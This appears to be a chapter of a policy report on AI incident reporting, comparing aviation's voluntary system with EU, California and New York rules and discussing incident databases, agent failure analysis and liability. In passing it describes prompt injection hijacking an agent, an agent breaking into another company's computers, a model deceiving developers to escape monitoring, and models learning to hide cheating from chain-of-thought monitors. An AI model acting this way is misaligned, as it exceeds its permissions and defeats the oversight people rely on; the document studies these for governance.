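The law requires car companies to report crashes to NHTSA. Aviation also has a voluntary system, in which pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. People who design reporting systems for other industries often use it as a starting point.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

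The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, exists to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can submit reports to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses.

Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report someone files with NASA to punish that person, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had no others in the previous five years. So a pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude by mistake has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

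NASA's analysts read the report, sometimes phone the pilot for details, and then remove the names. If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or the organization responsible, but they can't order anyone to fix it. The anonymous reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter describes the lessons to other pilots.

The alerts show that the system finds specific hazards, but nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines also adopted ground-proximity alarms, better simulators and more reliable engines. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and health care. That is plausible, but there is no comparison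 group of airlines without incident monitoring. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report.

This system would be difficult to copy for AI. A pilot was on the plane and usually knows about the mistake, but nobody at the chatbot company was present when Martin got his dosing advice. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is an employee who finds the 212 bad answers in the logs. That employee is more likely to fear the boss than a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers as well as collecting reports of harm.

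### What AI companies have to report

Both the EU and California require companies to report AI incidents, though some writers still say that only the EU does. California's requirement, in SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Mengesha and colleagues listed both, along with New York, whose requirement starts in 2027. Illinois passed a similar law after they wrote. Carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021.

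| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California |
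| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Contents | Relevant facts and possible fixes; the code adds a root-cause analysis | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes to follow | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Date, why the event qualifies, short description |
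| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same for systems under the AI Office; otherwise national law decides | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
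| Status in December 2026 | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | Applies, but to few if any systems yet | In force | Starts in January 2027 |

New York's deadline, recipient and fines are those the governor announced when signing the act in December 2025. The legislature later amended the act to adopt California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

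The definitions matter more than the deadlines. The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Martin's brain injury should qualify, so Article 55 would require a report if the developer learned of it and the chatbot ran on one of the most capable models.

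A *critical safety incident* in California is one of four much rarer events:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

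California's reporting rules don't cover Martin's injury or the suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI. A developer could face dozens of suits over its chatbot without having to report any of the deaths to the state. It also might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, unless the agent also deceived the developer or caused catastrophic damage.

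The deception clause is the only one that covers events in which nobody is hurt. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for the most informative reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what companies that sign the code must describe: the timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause. The companies must update the report every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems.

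Developers don't have to sign the code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But they have to report incidents whether or not they sign.

### What the EU postponed

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that Article 73 should let authorities spot harmful patterns in high-risk AI systems early. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and those that act as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices.

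The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. Article 73 has applied since 2 August, but the section that determines which systems are high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which companies Article 73 binds.

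Some systems may stay exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly (public authorities' systems have until August 2030 to comply). A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without its maker having to report serious incidents. Makers who keep retraining their models may lose this exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

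The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were unfinished. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonized standards by October 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gained Brussels time. Raposo objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and more time does not address that objection.

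Outside the EU and the United States, there are few rules for reporting AI incidents. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none created a duty to report near misses. They also found no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and a fault like bad chest pain advice would show up as a set of such incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

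### What incident databases can show

Because companies have had to report so little, researchers mostly study public databases, which volunteers and software compile mainly from news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha and colleagues point out that relying on news coverage favors sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm.

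The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. This doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because the count is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. If journalists became more interested in AI and reported a larger share of incidents, harm per use could have fallen in both cases.

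Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of totals. A database that records 2% of harms in each of two years can show whether harm is growing faster than use, because the 2% cancels out. They also recommend giving no answer when plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, which is wise given how poor the data are.

They tried their method on chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases. One of those last three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the increase in cases therefore probably comes from the three combined entries.

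The share of harms recorded probably also changed between those years. News coverage of the Raines' lawsuit in August 2025 may have led other families to look through their relatives' phones. Databases that rely on news reports therefore depend partly on lawsuits, so they are a poor check on what lawsuits miss.

Few entries in the AI Incident Database show why a system failed. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification that labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential", but no classification covers the whole database. News stories rarely contain the information needed to choose a label. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without knowing whether the training, the developer's instructions or a broken filter was responsible.

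### The records that explain an agent's failure

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a browser or an email account. Its failures are harder to explain than a chatbot's because more things could have gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes into faults in the system itself, conditions at the time, and errors in how the agent understood its situation or made decisions. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

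Yao's example, in which an agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while its user slept, shows why. The explanations below are invented, but each fits the known facts and calls for a different fix.

| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request was ambiguous | The exact prompt | Make the agent ask before it spends money |
| An email contained hidden instructions that took over the agent (a *prompt injection*) | Everything the agent read, including emails and web pages | Screen incoming text |
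| The agent could accept contracts when it only needed to arrange meetings | Its permissions and *tool calls* (requests it sent to other software) | Remove the permission |
| The developer had told it to finish tasks without asking questions | The *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
| The software around the model cut off the part of the email with the price | That software's code and logs | Repair the software and leave the model alone |
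| The model saw the price and misjudged what the user wanted | Its written reasoning and the model version | Retrain the model |

An investigator with only the signed contract couldn't rule out any of these. The prompt and tool calls would rule out some, and the investigator could test others by rerunning the same version of the model.

An agent's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, requires more caution to interpret. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for reasoning about how to cheat. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its intention to cheat rather than to stop cheating. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the agent meant well.

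Several companies may each hold part of these records. For example, a travel agency has the customer's request, the model's developer knows which version was used, and an email provider has the message with the hidden instructions. Companies also have good reasons not to keep everything. Detailed logs contain private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

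The AI Act now lets a regulator obtain some of this evidence. For most chatbots and agents built by the company that trained the underlying model, the 2026 amendments let the EU AI Office order access to the system, explanations of how it works, and the preservation of data and documents, which are powers no public database has. The reporting forms are less demanding. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes questions about the software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. Open questions like these can produce vague answers, so the form will be most useful if the authority follows up.

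### What rules can specify and where they fall short

Lawmakers can tell every developer which behavior to change without waiting for a report or a lawsuit. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks this rule if it built the system to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

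The European Union's regulation also lists possible safeguards in its recitals, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Few verdicts or insurance premiums have been this specific. Under the regulation, whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on the state of the art, so developers have to keep improving them.

Lawmakers agreed on this behavior relatively easily because hardly anyone defends it. Most of the dangerous things chatbots do are harder to define, and lawmakers often don't know about them yet. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The last of the Act's rules will apply in August 2028. If each model lasted the median 14 months, a developer would go through about six models between the proposal and that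 date.

Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting and transparency to liability, but concede that regulators struggle in much the same way as insurers to decide which safeguards to require. Even regulators with enough expertise would need the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in the 20 jurisdictions they studied have that power.

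A company can also satisfy a rule without making its product safer. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that this is especially easy with AI, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra risk assessments for Europe. Privacy law, by contrast, forced many companies to rebuild their systems. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customize for each market. That may be right for the companies that sign the code, but it doesn't apply to the paperwork that other companies produce for high-risk systems.

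Reporting rules also depend on a company noticing an incident and then admitting it. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Most of these incidents were problems that customers could see, unlike bad medical advice that sounds reasonable.

Whether a company admits an incident depends partly on the fine for staying silent. Suppose reporting raises the chance of a $20 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, an expected cost of $2 million. Under SB 53, a developer that hides the incident risks a fine of at most $1 million, so silence is cheaper even if the developer is certain to get caught. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion risks a fine of $600 million. Even a 1% chance of getting caught has an expected cost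 of $6 million, so reporting is cheaper. A developer might still report in California to protect its reputation, or because it expects an employee to reveal the incident.

### How reports and lawsuits affect each other

The $2 million in this example exists only because somebody might use the report in court. The Commission has tried to reassure developers by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a root-cause analysis that traces the incident to a filter the company had switched off would still be very useful to an injured person's lawyer, and a court could probably order the company to disclose it under the EU's new product liability rules.

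A company that is legally required to analyze an incident's cause can't avoid documenting its analysis, as some companies do after computer break-ins. Its lawyers can still make the analysis as bland as possible, and a regulator without access to the logs may not be able to tell that they have.

Aviation reduces this conflict by treating near misses and accidents differently. Reports of near misses go to NASA, and lawsuits are unlikely because nobody has been hurt. After an accident, injured people can sue and use the facts investigators collect, but federal law keeps the NTSB's own report out of the damages case. Investigators can therefore say what they think happened without deciding who pays. Hospitals' internal reviews have similar protection.

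A comparable rule for AI could protect the company's analysis but leave the prompts, logs and test results available to the court. Martin's family would still get the conversation and the 212 similar ones. They would lose the engineers' opinion about the cause and have to pay their own expert for one, but other users would benefit if the engineers wrote frankly.

The EU's AI Office may use what it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a family suing an AI developer probably couldn't obtain the file. But the office has to publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and the main content of the decision, and the family's lawyers could read those.

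Lawsuits can also reveal what nobody reported, as the hospital studies and the Raines' complaint showed, so a reporting rule can use them to prompt reports. A lawsuit already starts NHTSA's reporting deadline, and the EU's code makes developers watch the news, where a suit over a death is likely to appear. Under such a rule, a company that stayed silent about an incident would have to report it once the family sued.

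Rules can help courts decide what reasonable care requires. In American negligence law, breaking a safety statute generally counts as carelessness or as evidence of it, while obeying one is usually not a complete defense. A developer that ignored a rule on dosing advice would therefore be more likely to lose a negligence suit than one that followed it.

Most of the AI Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems will start to apply about one to two years after the new product liability rules, so European courts will have little help from them in early cases. Judges will have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, and developers will have to guess what judges will decide.

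Reports could also help insurers set premiums more accurately. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that mandatory reporting would build up the data that cyber insurers lacked for two decades. An insurer would need to know how often each kind of failure leads to harm, so a short description sent to one state office would not be enough.

### Lawsuits, premiums, rules and incident reports on the four tests

These ratings apply to harm from chatbots and AI agents as of early December 2026. For driverless cars, incident reports would score higher on coverage, and insurance premiums would score higher on accuracy.

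| | Specificity | Timeliness | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | High for complaints that quote the conversation; low for verdicts and settlements | Medium: some families sue within months, but judgments take years | Low: few injured people sue, and near misses don't lead to damages | Medium: many claims involve no error, though most malpractice payments did |
| Insurance premiums | Low: one price covers all of a product's behaviors unless the insurer tests them | Low: prices usually change once a year and follow claims that arrive late | Low: exclusions are spreading, and the biggest developers bear most large losses themselves | Low for small firms, whose claims depend mostly on luck; better for firms with many claims |
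| Rules | High if they name a behavior, as the ban on intimate images does; low if they only require risk management | High for known dangers, since they apply before anyone is hurt; low for new ones, since laws take years | Medium: they bind every company in scope, but only for behavior that lawmakers foresaw | Medium: a breach can be easy to check, but a company can comply without being safe |
| Incident reports | High with logs and a root-cause analysis; low in databases built from news stories | High: days or weeks after the company learns of the incident, though it may learn late | Low: state laws cover only extreme events, and almost no law covers near misses | Medium: the company describes its own failure, and a regulator may not be able to check |
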